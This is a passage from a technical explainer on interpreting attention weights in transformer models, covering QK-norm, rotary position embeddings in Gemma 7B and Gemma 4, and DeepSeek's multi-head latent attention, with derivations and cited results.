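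The models without LayerNorm have different weights from the original. In these models, $W_{QK}/\bar\sigma^2$ gives the exact attention score, apart from the bias terms, for any vectors the head reads. A table computed from this matrix describes the retrained model, whose first-token vectors have ordinary length and whose confidence neurons do nothing. Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings about such a model carry over to the original. Past the first layer, placing $W_{QK}$ between two embedding matrices still captures only the part of the score that comes from the embeddings.

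### Normalising queries and keys instead of the stream

Many recent open models also normalise the queries and keys, after the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and before the dot product. This step is usually called QK-norm. According to *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), it is the only difference between the reference code for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama, apart from an optional setting that is off by default. The Qwen3 report, which Türkoğlu quotes, gives stable training as the reason for it. Large queries and keys can produce scores so large that the softmax puts all its weight on one token, which makes training erratic.

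According to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), QK-norm replaced Gemma 2's cap on attention scores. Gemma 4 keeps QK-norm (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses it, and Olmo 3's architecture largely follows OLMo 2's, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) again cites training stability as the reason for using QK-norm.

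Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, work out what folds. They wanted to combine QK-norm with a compressed form of attention that avoids storing full keys, but the algebra also holds for ordinary attention. With $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ for the learned gains, and rotary embeddings left aside, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q\odot\gamma_k)\,W_K\,x_j}{S^q_i\,S^k_j},\qquad S^q_i=\mathrm{RMS}(W_Q x_i),\quad S^k_j=\mathrm{RMS}(W_K x_j).$$

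The gains fold into the query-key product. This leaves one number per query and one per key, which no fixed matrix can absorb. As with LayerNorm, the query's number changes only how sharp its attention row is, while the key's number can change which token gets the most attention. Dividing raw products of 4 and 3 by key scales of 2 and 1 again gives 2 and 3, which reverses their order.

In a model without biases, QK-norm removes the scale of the residual stream from the attention score completely. Dividing $x_j$ by $\sigma_j$ also divides the key by $\sigma_j$, and normalising the key cancels this. Only what passes through $W_K$ can change the key's scale. In the earlier example, an MLP layer reduced the embedding's contribution from 5 to 3 by adding a vector that the head did not read. With QK-norm, such a vector has no effect on the score. But anything that the head does read in the key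 still changes the weight of everything else it reads there. Past the first layer, $S^k_j$ therefore still depends on the text, and no one can compute it for the whole vocabulary in advance.

QK-norm also discards information that other models use. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) swapped the lengths of keys at the same position in different texts, without changing their directions, in models with 190 million parameters. With standard attention, the loss rose by 0.188, far more than it rose when LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 Small, so key length carries information about individual tokens that the model needs. With QK-norm, the loss rose by only 0.00012, as expected, since all keys then have nearly the same length. *QUEST* (2026) reports that models with QK-norm almost never solved an artificial task in which the lengths of the input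 vectors give a first clue to the answer.

Without QK-norm, a column of the query-key table can have large entries because the token's key is long, and the head does attend to such tokens more strongly. With QK-norm, large entries can't be interpreted until the column is divided by the key's scale. After this division, a score depends only on the gains and the angle between query and key. If all gains are 1 and a head has 128 coordinates, no score can exceed $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) similarly describes the size of the scores as no longer dependent on the length of the input vectors and instead controlled by the learned gains.

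Models also differ in which coordinates they normalise together. Qwen3 normalises each head separately. According to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 compute one scale over the queries of all heads in a layer and another over the keys. In these two models, a very long key for a token in one head reduces that token's scores in all the other heads of the layer, so one can't compute a head's scores from its own matrices alone.

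QK-norm does not affect the output-value side, where these models follow different designs. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each attention layer instead of its input, so a single divisor applies to everything the layer writes at a position, whichever head or attended token it comes from. Within one layer, this makes output-value tables easier to compare than in GPT-2. But the divisor depends on the combined output of all heads, and ignoring it gives badly wrong sizes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the separate contributions of the heads in an OLMo model added up to 3.05 times the actual output before the calculation included the normalisation, and 0.9999 times afterwards. That correction uses the scale measured at a particular token, so it is exact for a given text but cannot go into a table for all texts.

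Gemma 2, 3 and 4 normalise both the input and the output of their attention layers. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the result for Gemma 2, in which each attended token's contribution is divided by both that token's own scale and the scale of the combined output.

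## Gemma 7B and rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token's embedding. Most open models since then, including Gemma 7B, which Google released in 2024, have instead used rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys by angles proportional to position. Gemma 7B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, and every query and key has 256 coordinates. Because RoPE does not rotate the values, it changes the query-key tables but leaves the output-value tables as they were.

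### A rotation between the query and key matrices

RoPE groups the 256 coordinates of a query into 128 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$ it rotates pair $m$ by the angle $i\theta_m$. It does the same to the key at position $j$, with the angle $j\theta_m$. The rates fall from pair to pair in a geometric series,

$$\theta_m=b^{-2(m-1)/d_h},\qquad m=1,\dots,d_h/2,$$

where $d_h$ is the head dimension and $b$ is a fixed number called the base, 10,000 in Gemma 7B. The first pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the last by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

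Let $R$ be the matrix that turns every pair by its own rate, so that $R^i$ is the rotation at position $i$. The transpose of a rotation undoes it, which means that $(R^i)^\top R^j=R^{j-i}$. With the offset $r=i-j$, the score is

$$s_{ij}=(R^iW_Qx_i)^\top(R^jW_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top R^{-r}W_K\,x_j .$$

As Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, point out, this holds for any query and key matrices. Moving both tokens 500 places further along changes nothing, but moving one of them closer to the other does. The rotation sits between the two weight matrices, so there is no single query-key product. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, describes RoPE as using a distinct bilinear form at each distance. In a first layer, where the head reads only embeddings, each of these forms gives its own table,

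$$T_r=W_E^\top\,W_Q^\top R^{-r}W_K\,W_E ,$$

and since Gemma 7B handles texts of about 8,000 tokens, each head has about 8,000 tables.

Multiplying $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ directly, as one would for GPT-2, gives $T_0$. This table applies only at offset zero, when a token attends to itself, so the head uses only the diagonal of $T_0$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50,000 cells out of 2.5 billion. The other cells, such as the one for " K" attending to " Israel", hold scores that the head never computes.

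### How 256 tables generate all the others

The 8,000 tables have a lot in common. Take one pair, with query coordinates $(q_1,q_2)$ and key coordinates $(k_1,k_2)$. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write its contribution to the score as

$$a\cos(\theta_m r)+b\sin(\theta_m r),\qquad a=q_1k_1+q_2k_2,\quad b=q_1k_2-q_2k_1 .$$

(This $b$ has nothing to do with the base.) Neither $a$ nor $b$ depends on the offset. If we compute them for every combination of attending and attended token, we get a cosine table $A_m$ and a sine table $B_m$ for each pair, and every $T_r$ is a weighted sum of these:

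$$T_r=\sum_{m}\bigl(A_m\cos(\theta_m r)+B_m\sin(\theta_m r)\bigr).$$

Each coordinate pair has two tables, so the number of tables equals the head dimension, which is 256 in Gemma 7B. Each table has rank at most two because it is built from two query coordinates and two key coordinates. Together, the tables therefore contain no more information than the query and key matrices and the embeddings. At $r=0$ every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so the directly multiplied table is the sum of the cosine tables and omits the sine tables.

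Suppose the query and key of one pair both have length 1 and point in the same direction, so that $a=1$ and $b=0$. If the pair turns by 1 radian per token, its contribution is 1 at offset 0, 0.54 at offset 1, −0.42 at offset 2 and −0.99 at offset 3, so it lowers the attention score at offset 3 almost as much as it raises it at offset 0. If the pair turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the contribution is still 0.995 at offset 1,000 and falls to 0.54 only at offset 10,000.

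Now suppose the key is a quarter turn ahead of the query, so $a=0$ and $b=1$. For the fast pair, the contributions at offsets 0 to 3 are 0, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.14. The directly multiplied table has a zero here, although the pair contributes strongly when the tokens are one or two places apart.

A pair's rotation rate determines how long its contribution stays nearly constant. Over 10 tokens, the slower half of Gemma 7B's pairs turn by at most 0.1 radian, which changes each pair's contribution by at most a tenth of its maximum size. Over 100 tokens, only the slowest quarter stay within 0.1 radian, and over 1,000 tokens even the slowest pair turns slightly more than that. A table made from the slow pairs alone therefore describes part of the score reasonably well at short range, but no single table is useful for the fast pairs.

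Building the tables also requires knowing which coordinates form a pair. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), all four models it studied pair coordinate $j$ with coordinate $j+d_h/2$, not with its neighbour. A wrong pairing is easy to miss because the directly multiplied table sums over all coordinates and is correct under any pairing. The tables for all other offsets will be wrong.

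### Encodings that keep the table fixed

Other position encodings do not change the token-with-token term. Adding position vectors, whether learned or sinusoidal, only adds three further terms to the score, as in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues. Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) is simpler still, because it only subtracts a penalty $\mu r$ from the ordinary product of query and key, where $\mu$ is fixed for each head before training. One table and one number therefore describe a head's scores at all offsets. O'Desky contrasts RoPE, which puts all the position information into the term that is bilinear in the two tokens, with ALiBi, which puts all of it into a term that does not depend on them.

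Singh and colleagues compared these encodings on a small artificial task in which a model with one layer and one head has to copy the token a fixed number of places back. They trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned position vectors, accuracy on longer sequences fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing, because the vectors for the later positions had not been trained. With RoPE, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens when the target was the previous token. With ALiBi, accuracy was about 97% for the previous token but only 11 to 13% when the target was two places back, because a penalty that grows steadily with distance cannot single out the second-nearest token.

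They also tried a bias like the one in Google's T5 model, which learns a separate number for each offset and adds it to the score. The model with this bias learned to select the target at either distance, although its accuracy fell faster than RoPE's on long sequences. So a head can pick out a chosen offset and still have one fixed token-to-token table. With RoPE, the preferred offset can also differ between pairs of tokens, which is why the table depends on the offset.

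### Which frequencies Gemma 7B uses

How badly RoPE spoils a head's table depends on whether the head relies on fast or slow pairs. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Gemma 7B. The paper first disputes the usual justification for RoPE, that it makes attention decay with distance. Such decay appears if all queries and keys are the same vector, but for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance.

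They also proved that for any query and any offset there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that offset. The proof constructs the key by rotating the query forward by the chosen number of steps $n$. If $q_m$ is the part of the query in pair $m$, the score at offset $r$ is then

$$\sum_m \lVert q_m\rVert^2\cos\bigl(\theta_m(r-n)\bigr),$$

and all the cosines equal 1 together only when $r=n$. Large cells in $T_0$ therefore need not mark the token pairs between which a head attends most strongly. A pair with a small cell there may have a very large one in $T_3$.

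To find out which pairs matter in the trained model, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each two-coordinate piece of the queries and keys on ten Shakespeare quotations. The length of the query piece times the length of the key piece is the largest contribution the pair can make at any offset, which is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ in the notation above. In every layer, the slowest pairs had by far the greatest lengths. The fast pairs had noticeable lengths mainly in the first and last layers. Prompts in Italian and Chinese, Python code and arithmetic gave almost the same results. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

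Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, although it has a base of 500,000 and handles texts of 128,000 tokens. The bands of long queries and keys begin at about 0.0006 radian per token in Gemma 7B and, by Barbero and colleagues' formula, at about 0.0003 in Llama. These rates are slow, but at 0.0006 radian per token a pair still turns by about 5 radians over 8,000 tokens, which is most of a full circle.

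### Heads that attend to a fixed offset

The few heads that rely on the fastest-rotating pairs attend almost entirely by position. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, each token attends to itself in one head and to the previous token in another. To check whether these heads work like the construction in their proof, Barbero and colleagues compared the actual scores with the maximum that the lengths of the query and key vectors allow.

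In the self-attending head, one token's score was 157 for itself, out of a possible 204, and 77 for the token before it. In the previous-token head, one token's score was 31 for the token before it, out of a possible 77, and only 3 for itself. The directly multiplied table is for offset zero, so it contains the 3 but not the 31, and someone reading it would have no reason to think the head does much. An exact table for offset 1, which would contain the 31, could also be computed, because the head is in the first layer and reads only embeddings.

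A head with a fixed table can't attend in this way on its own. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a text of a start token followed by the same word twice. Without a position encoding, the two copies of the word have identical keys and therefore identical scores, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. With RoPE, making the queries and keys longer concentrates the attention on the chosen offset as sharply as one likes.

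*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) lists the heads in Gemma 7B that attend at a constant offset. Of the model's 448 heads, it lists nearly 80 at offset 0, about 40 at offset 1, six at offset 2, two at offset 3 and one at offset 4. Some heads are listed at more than one offset. For many of these heads, a description such as "attends to the previous token" would be more informative than any token-to-token table.

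### A slow pair that recognises the start of the text

Barbero and colleagues call the use of slow pairs "semantic" because a pair that barely turns can respond to what a token is regardless of its position. Their most detailed example shows how little information a slow pair may carry. One head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the start of every text. It uses fast pairs to find the apostrophe and one slow pair, number 119 of 128, to find the start token. This slow pair turns by 0.0002 radian per token.

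All ordinary tokens have roughly the same query in this pair, $(-4.1,\,11.3)$, and roughly the same key, $(11.2,\,-3.5)$. The start token's key is $(-2.5,\,1.3)$. Without the rotation, an ordinary token's query has a dot product of −85.5 with another ordinary token's key and +24.9 with the start token's key. The model divides both by 16, the square root of the head dimension. The corresponding cosine table would have two distinct columns, one for the start token and one for everything else. A long vector in a slow pair therefore does not guarantee a rich table of word associations. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) reports unusually large values in slow pairs in two other models, Phi-1 and Llama-2-7B.

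With the sine terms included, the same vectors can be used to calculate the offset at which the mechanism would stop working. For an ordinary query, the start token contributes $24.9\cos(\theta r)+22.9\sin(\theta r)$ and an ordinary token contributes $-85.5\cos(\theta r)-112.2\sin(\theta r)$. Up to 8,000 tokens, the first expression stays positive and the second negative. The start token's contribution turns negative at an offset of about 11,000, and an ordinary token's turns positive at about 12,000. In a text of 15,000 tokens, an ordinary token 14,000 places back would contribute about +53 and the start token about −24, so the slow pair would favour the ordinary token over the start token, the reverse of what the mechanism requires. Such a text is beyond Gemma 7B's context limit, and within that limit the table's two columns at least keep their signs.

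Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this for a head with a single rotating pair. In a long enough text, the rotation reaches an angle at which the target token no longer has the highest score, so the head can't attend to it reliably at every position. The proof covers only one pair, and real heads combine many, but the slow bands are often narrow enough for one pair to dominate. They think this is why Meta raised the base for Llama 3. Over 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair would complete about two turns with a base of 10,000, but it turns only about a quarter of a radian with a base of 500,000.

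### Training without the slowest rotations

If slow pairs serve to recognise tokens and their rotation only interferes with this, removing the rotation should not make a model worse. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, a modification that rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs. They trained models with Gemma's 2-billion-parameter architecture from scratch, separately on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Training ran for 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens. They report perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

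| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% of pairs rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest 25% of pairs rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest 25% of pairs left out of the rotation | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Rotating 75% of the pairs gave the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but the advantage over ordinary RoPE was half a percent on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2. With only one number per setting, the difference could be chance. The change did no harm, which is what matters for tables. In each head of that model, a quarter of the pairs have no rotation, and their cosine tables add up to a single table that is valid at every offset. This table describes only part of the score, because the rest still varies with the offset.

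Barbero and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test longer contexts, where they expected the largest benefit. They also caution that the pairs that rotate at medium speeds may still play a role, because their queries and keys are shorter but not zero-length.

### Replacing trained rotations by the identity

Lengths give only an upper limit on a pair's influence. A more direct test is to remove a pair's rotation from a trained model and see how much the attention pattern changes. Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, did this in Qwen3-4B, with checks on other Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1. For each pair in each head, they measured the effect of deleting the pair's contribution to the scores. Separately, they measured the effect of keeping the contribution but computing it without the rotation, as in a fixed table. In both cases, they compared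 the old and new attention patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled to be 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap.

The pairs divided into two groups at a band of fairly slow rotation rates. For pairs in this band and faster ones, removing the rotation disturbed the pattern about as selectively as deleting the pair's contribution, so the rotation mattered where the pair did. For slower pairs, removing the rotation generally had much less effect, although deleting the contribution could change the pattern a lot. A fixed table holds only for these slowest pairs, which matter most in heads that retrieve relevant passages from far back in the text. Many heads use both kinds of pair, so one can't simply sort heads into those with a usable table and those without.

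Shi and colleagues trained models with 380 million parameters to see what determines the location of the band. With training sequences of 2,048 tokens, the band was at pairs that take about 2,650 to 3,500 tokens for a full turn. Raising the base from 10,000 to a million moved the band to different pairs, but their turning times were nearly the same, 2,650 to 4,080 tokens. Training on sequences of 4,096 tokens moved it to pairs that take about 6,300 tokens. Whether a pair's rotation is slow enough to ignore therefore depends on how far the pair turns over the length of a training sequence, so a rate that is negligible in one model may matter in another.

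The band's rotations matter in long texts, even though they are slow enough to seem negligible in short ones. When Shi and colleagues replaced only these rotations with the identity in a trained model, average accuracy on retrieval tasks fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, and accuracy on one task with long documents fell from 17.6% to 2.2%. Accuracy on short commonsense questions hardly changed (42.66% to 42.63%). A fixed table that included these pairs might therefore pass a test on short sentences but fail on long documents.

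A model trained from the start without rotation in the band and in all slower pairs, 11 of its 32 pairs in total, did at least as well on both kinds of task. It also did much better on texts longer than its training sequences, though not at every length. It found one planted sentence in 4,000 tokens, the simplest test, with 98% accuracy, against 0.2% for ordinary RoPE. As with LayerNorm, a model can learn during training to do without a component whose later removal would make it worse. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues removed one pair's rotation at a time. A fixed table for all the slow pairs removes many rotations at once, and small errors might add up.

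Wu and colleagues object to calling slow pairs non-positional, because even a slow pair changes the score with distance, only more gradually. They argue that training favours the rates that suit the distances over which words in the data depend on one another. If the dependencies extend over $W$ tokens, the most useful rate is $\pi/W$, the fastest at which the score still changes steadily over the whole range. They confirmed this with a small attention-only network on artificial sequences whose dependency length they could set. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found the contributions spread almost evenly over all rates before training and concentrated in slow pairs afterwards, with little difference between general instructions and mathematics problems. This stability supports choosing the slow pairs in advance, without looking at each new text.

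The concentration is not universal. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) found it in a model with 253 million parameters, which did not use its fastest pairs. But in Llama-3-8B, *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a first-layer head that uses all its pairs fairly evenly and spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens, while a head in a late layer uses only a few pairs and attends to one or two tokens at a time. The paper proposes letting every head learn its own rates. The decomposition into cosine and sine tables would still hold for such heads, but the rates would differ from head to head.

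### Gemma 4 and layers without rotation

Google adopted p-RoPE in Gemma 4 (2026). According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, most layers are local, attending only to a window of recent tokens, and rotate all their pairs. One layer in six (one in five in the smallest model) is global and can attend to the whole text. The global layers use p-RoPE with $p=0.25$ and a base of a million. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) specifies that the first 25% of the pairs rotate and the rest are left unchanged.

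In a global layer's head, the table at offset $r$ is then

$$T_r=\sum_{m\ \text{unrotated}}A_m\;+\sum_{m\ \text{rotated}}\bigl(A_m\cos(\theta_m r)+B_m\sin(\theta_m r)\bigr).$$

The first sum covers three quarters of the pairs and is a fixed table. By the formula for the rates, the slowest rotating pair completes a turn in fewer than 200 tokens, so at larger distances the second sum fluctuates with no steady trend. Gemma 4 also normalises queries and keys. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the key's scale is the same at every offset and the fixed table needs only one correction per key.

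In the 2-billion-parameter experiment, rotating only 25% of the pairs was worse than rotating all of them. But that experiment applied the setting to every layer, whereas Gemma 4's local layers keep the full rotation and can presumably supply the missing positional information. Google chose partial rotation partly to save memory. The larger Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values in their global layers, so they need to store each unrotated coordinate only once. Storing one full vector and a rotated copy of a quarter of it takes 1.25 units of memory instead of 2, which is the 37.5% saving given in the report. DeepSeek's models also separate rotated and unrotated coordinates because of how they store keys. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not state how much this choice reduces quality, but *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters reached about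 the same final loss as with full RoPE when they rotated as little as 10% of the coordinates.

Some recent models use no position encoding in their global layers. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, describe how successive model generations moved from RoPE in the global layers to p-RoPE and then to no position encoding. They name Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a recent example. Kimi K3's other layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In an unrotated layer, $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the correct product at every offset, just as in GPT-2.

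*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) studied models that mix rotated and unrotated heads, and found that the unrotated heads spread their attention more widely and mainly serve to roughly locate the relevant region of a text. Adding random noise to the unrotated attention harmed performance on long texts less than adding the same noise to the rotated attention. A fixed table for an unrotated head would therefore cover broad attention, while much of the more precise attention happens in layers where the table still depends on the offset.

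An unrotated layer also gets information about position from its input. Dawes and colleagues explain this with local layers that attend to a window of 64 tokens. At the start of training, such a layer writes roughly the average of the last 64 values at each position. Neighbouring positions share 63 of these values, positions ten apart share 54, and positions more than 64 apart share none. Vectors at nearby positions are therefore more similar than vectors at distant ones, whatever the tokens are. A later head without rotation can use this similarity to favour recent tokens. In models with 120 and 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found the effect in the residual stream before training, and it grew stronger during training. In the trained models, it also appeared in the attention scores of the unrotated layers.

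A table built from the embeddings alone leaves out this preference for recent tokens, because the preference comes from what the local layers have written into the residual stream.

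## DeepSeek's compressed attention and the merging of query and key weights

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek left part of each attention head unrotated so that it could multiply the query and key matrices together in advance, as one does for a query-key table. A model with compressed keys then needs much less computation to run, but the matrices can't be combined this way where rotary embeddings are applied. DeepSeek's solution, multi-head latent attention, first appeared in its model DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. It gives every head one query-key product that is the same at all offsets, plus a small rotated part.

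### Storing one small vector per token

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token attends to the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier keys and values at every step, the model stores them in a key-value cache. A layer with $n_h$ heads of $d_h$ coordinates each stores $2n_hd_h$ numbers per token. In a model with 60 layers, each with 128 heads of 128 coordinates, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 390 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

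An older remedy is to let several heads share one key and one value. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) describes this grouped-query attention as nearly ubiquitous in modern open models. Multi-query attention is the extreme case, in which all heads share a single key and value. It saves memory but performs worse than giving every head its own keys and values, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025).

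Multi-head latent attention keeps separate keys and values but does not store them. A matrix $W_D$, common to all heads of a layer, compresses the residual stream vector into a short latent vector $c_j$. Each head has two further matrices that rebuild its own key and value from it:

$$c_j=W_Dx_j,\qquad k_j=W_{UK}\,c_j,\qquad v_j=W_{UV}\,c_j .$$

The cache holds only the latent vector $c_j$ and a small rotary key, explained below. In DeepSeek-V2, $c_j$ has length $4\,d_h$ and the rotary key has length $0.5\,d_h$, where $d_h$ is the length of one head's key, so the cache stores $4.5\,d_h$ numbers per token in each layer.

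| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | With 128 heads of 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | $2n_hd_h$ | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | $16d_h$ | 2,048 |
| Multi-query attention | $2d_h$ | 256 |
| Multi-head latent attention | $4.5d_h$ | 576 |

With these dimensions, the 390 gigabytes shrink to about 7. The compression restricts the heads jointly, because their 16,384 key coordinates and 16,384 value coordinates must all come from the same 512-coordinate latent vector. It does not restrict any single head, whose key has only 128 coordinates.

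### Why only the product of the matrices is needed

Storing $c_j$ saves memory, but rebuilding the keys would take a lot of computation. In the example, rebuilding one earlier token's keys for all heads takes $512\times 16{,}384$, or about 8.4 million, multiplications per layer. The model would have to repeat this for every earlier token each time it generates a new one.

Without a position encoding, it never has to rebuild them. The score is

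$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^\top W_{UK}\,c_j=x_i^\top\left(W_Q^\top W_{UK}\right)c_j ,$$

so one can multiply the two matrices in the bracket once, after training. Engineers call this absorbing $W_{UK}$ into the query matrix. Each head then turns the attending token's vector into a query with 512 coordinates and compares it directly with the stored vector. For 128 heads this takes 65,536 multiplications per earlier token, 128 times fewer than rebuilding the keys.

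This is the same step that led to the query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the one-layer model, since a head's full key matrix is now $W_K=W_{UK}W_D$. The engineers merge only $W_Q^\top W_{UK}$ and keep $W_D$ separate because they store its output. Getting a token-to-token table would also require multiplying by $W_D$ and the embeddings.

*LIMINAL* (2025) notes in its description of DeepSeek-V3 that the matrix that rebuilds the values can similarly be merged with the output projection. A head can then multiply the weighted average of the latent vectors by $W_OW_{UV}$, so it never computes individual values either.

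*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model, describes both ways of running the same weights. The model normally uses the merged form, in which all heads read the same stored vector, but it rebuilds the keys for short prompts, where that is faster. Both methods give the same results, apart from rounding.

### Splitting each head in two

With rotary embeddings, the rotation acts on the rebuilt key and therefore sits between the two matrices that are supposed to merge:

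$$s_{ij}=x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top R^{-r}W_{UK}\,c_j .$$

The precomputed matrix would differ for every offset $r$, as Gemma 7B's query-key tables do. The engineers could store the full rotated keys, which gives up the memory saving, or rebuild all keys at every step, which Wang and Kantarcioglu say takes significant computation.

DeepSeek instead gave each head a second, smaller query and key that carry the rotation, and left the original ones unrotated. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the equations. A separate matrix $W_{KR}$ computes the rotary key directly from the attention layer's input, bypassing the latent vector, and all heads share this key. Each head has its own rotary query. The model appends the rotary coordinates to the unrotated ones, so the dot product becomes a sum of two parts:

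$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_{UK}W_D\,x_j\;+\;x_i^\top W_{QR}^\top R^{-r}W_{KR}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h+d_h^R}} .$$

Here $d_h^R$ is the number of rotary coordinates. It is 64 for a head with 128 unrotated coordinates, so a third of the query and key coordinates rotate. The model also compresses its queries, which saves memory during training but does not affect the cache. $W_Q$ and $W_{QR}$ in the formula are therefore each the product of a compressing matrix and an expanding matrix.

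DeepSeek reported that this design performed better than standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising, because low-rank matrices can hold less information than the full ones they replace. They suspect that the separate rotary part produced the gain, but note that DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates it. Their guess is compatible with the results of Barbero and colleagues, whose models did slightly better with a quarter of the pairs unrotated.

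### What a weight reading gains

In the first layer, the unrotated part (usually called the content part) gives one table per head that is valid at every offset:

$$W_E^\top\,W_Q^\top W_{UK}W_D\,W_E .$$

The rotary part still needs the cosine and sine tables described for Gemma 7B, but it has only 64 coordinates, so it needs 64 tables instead of 256.

The shared matrix $W_D$ also makes heads easier to compare. Multiplying it by the embeddings gives each vocabulary token a latent vector of 512 numbers, and every head's content table and output-value table in that layer depend on the attended token only through this vector. If two tokens have the same latent vector, first-layer heads can distinguish them as attended tokens only through the rotary key.

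The content table might not show where the head attends. The content and rotary parts of the score are added before the softmax, and the design doesn't limit the size of the rotary part. A DeepSeek head with 32 rotating pairs could therefore still attend by position alone, as some heads in Gemma 7B do.

A scale that depends on the input also remains. The equations in the DeepSeek-V3 report omit it, but *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026), which specifies the model's attention formally, places a normalisation between the compression and the matrices that produce keys and values. If this is an RMSNorm with gains $G$, the gains fold into the neighbouring weights and a divisor $\rho_j=\mathrm{RMS}(W_Dx_j)$ is left over. Apart from factors that are the same for the whole row, the score is then

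$$\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_{UK}\,G\,W_D\,x_j}{\rho_j}+\frac{x_i^\top W_{QR}^\top R^{-r}W_{KR}\,x_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the usual scale of the residual stream. It cancels in the content part for the same reason as under QK-norm, but not in the rotary part, which has no second normalisation in these equations. The two parts of one score therefore have different divisors, and their balance can vary from token to token.

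Suppose a token scores 6 from content and 2 from the rotary part, for a total of 8, and a competing token scores 6. An earlier layer then adds a component to the first token's vector that passes through $W_D$ but that only another head uses. If this doubles $\rho_j$, the content score falls to 3 and the total to 5, so the competing token gets more attention. Because all heads share the latent vector, a component that one head uses changes the scale for the others, on both the key and value sides. As with LayerNorm's scale, one can correct a table for $\rho_j$ in advance only in the first layer.

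All of this follows from the equations, but only experiments can show whether content tables predict the attention of a trained DeepSeek model. The one interpretability study of this design discussed here did not test this.

### A small model with latent attention

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) describe *Through the Bottleneck* as the first mechanistic interpretability study of multi-head latent attention. They trained a model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and 8 heads per layer, first on web text, code and mathematics and then on simple children's stories. Each head has 48 content and 16 rotary coordinates, and the latent vector has 128. They report that the cache is 81% smaller than with standard attention.

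They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recover information from the latent vector and from the full residual stream. In layer 12, the probes gave these accuracies:

| Information | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |

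The probe's 21.7% accuracy on the latent vector is about three and a half times the 6.25% expected from guessing the bin, and more than half of its accuracy on the residual stream. S and colleagues consider 21.7% near chance and conclude that the latent vector contains only content and that the model discards position. Part of the accuracy could come from the tokens themselves, since children's stories tend to open with similar words, but the result does not establish that the content part is free of position. The vectors that enter a fixed query-key product can carry position from earlier layers, as Dawes and colleagues found for other unrotated heads.

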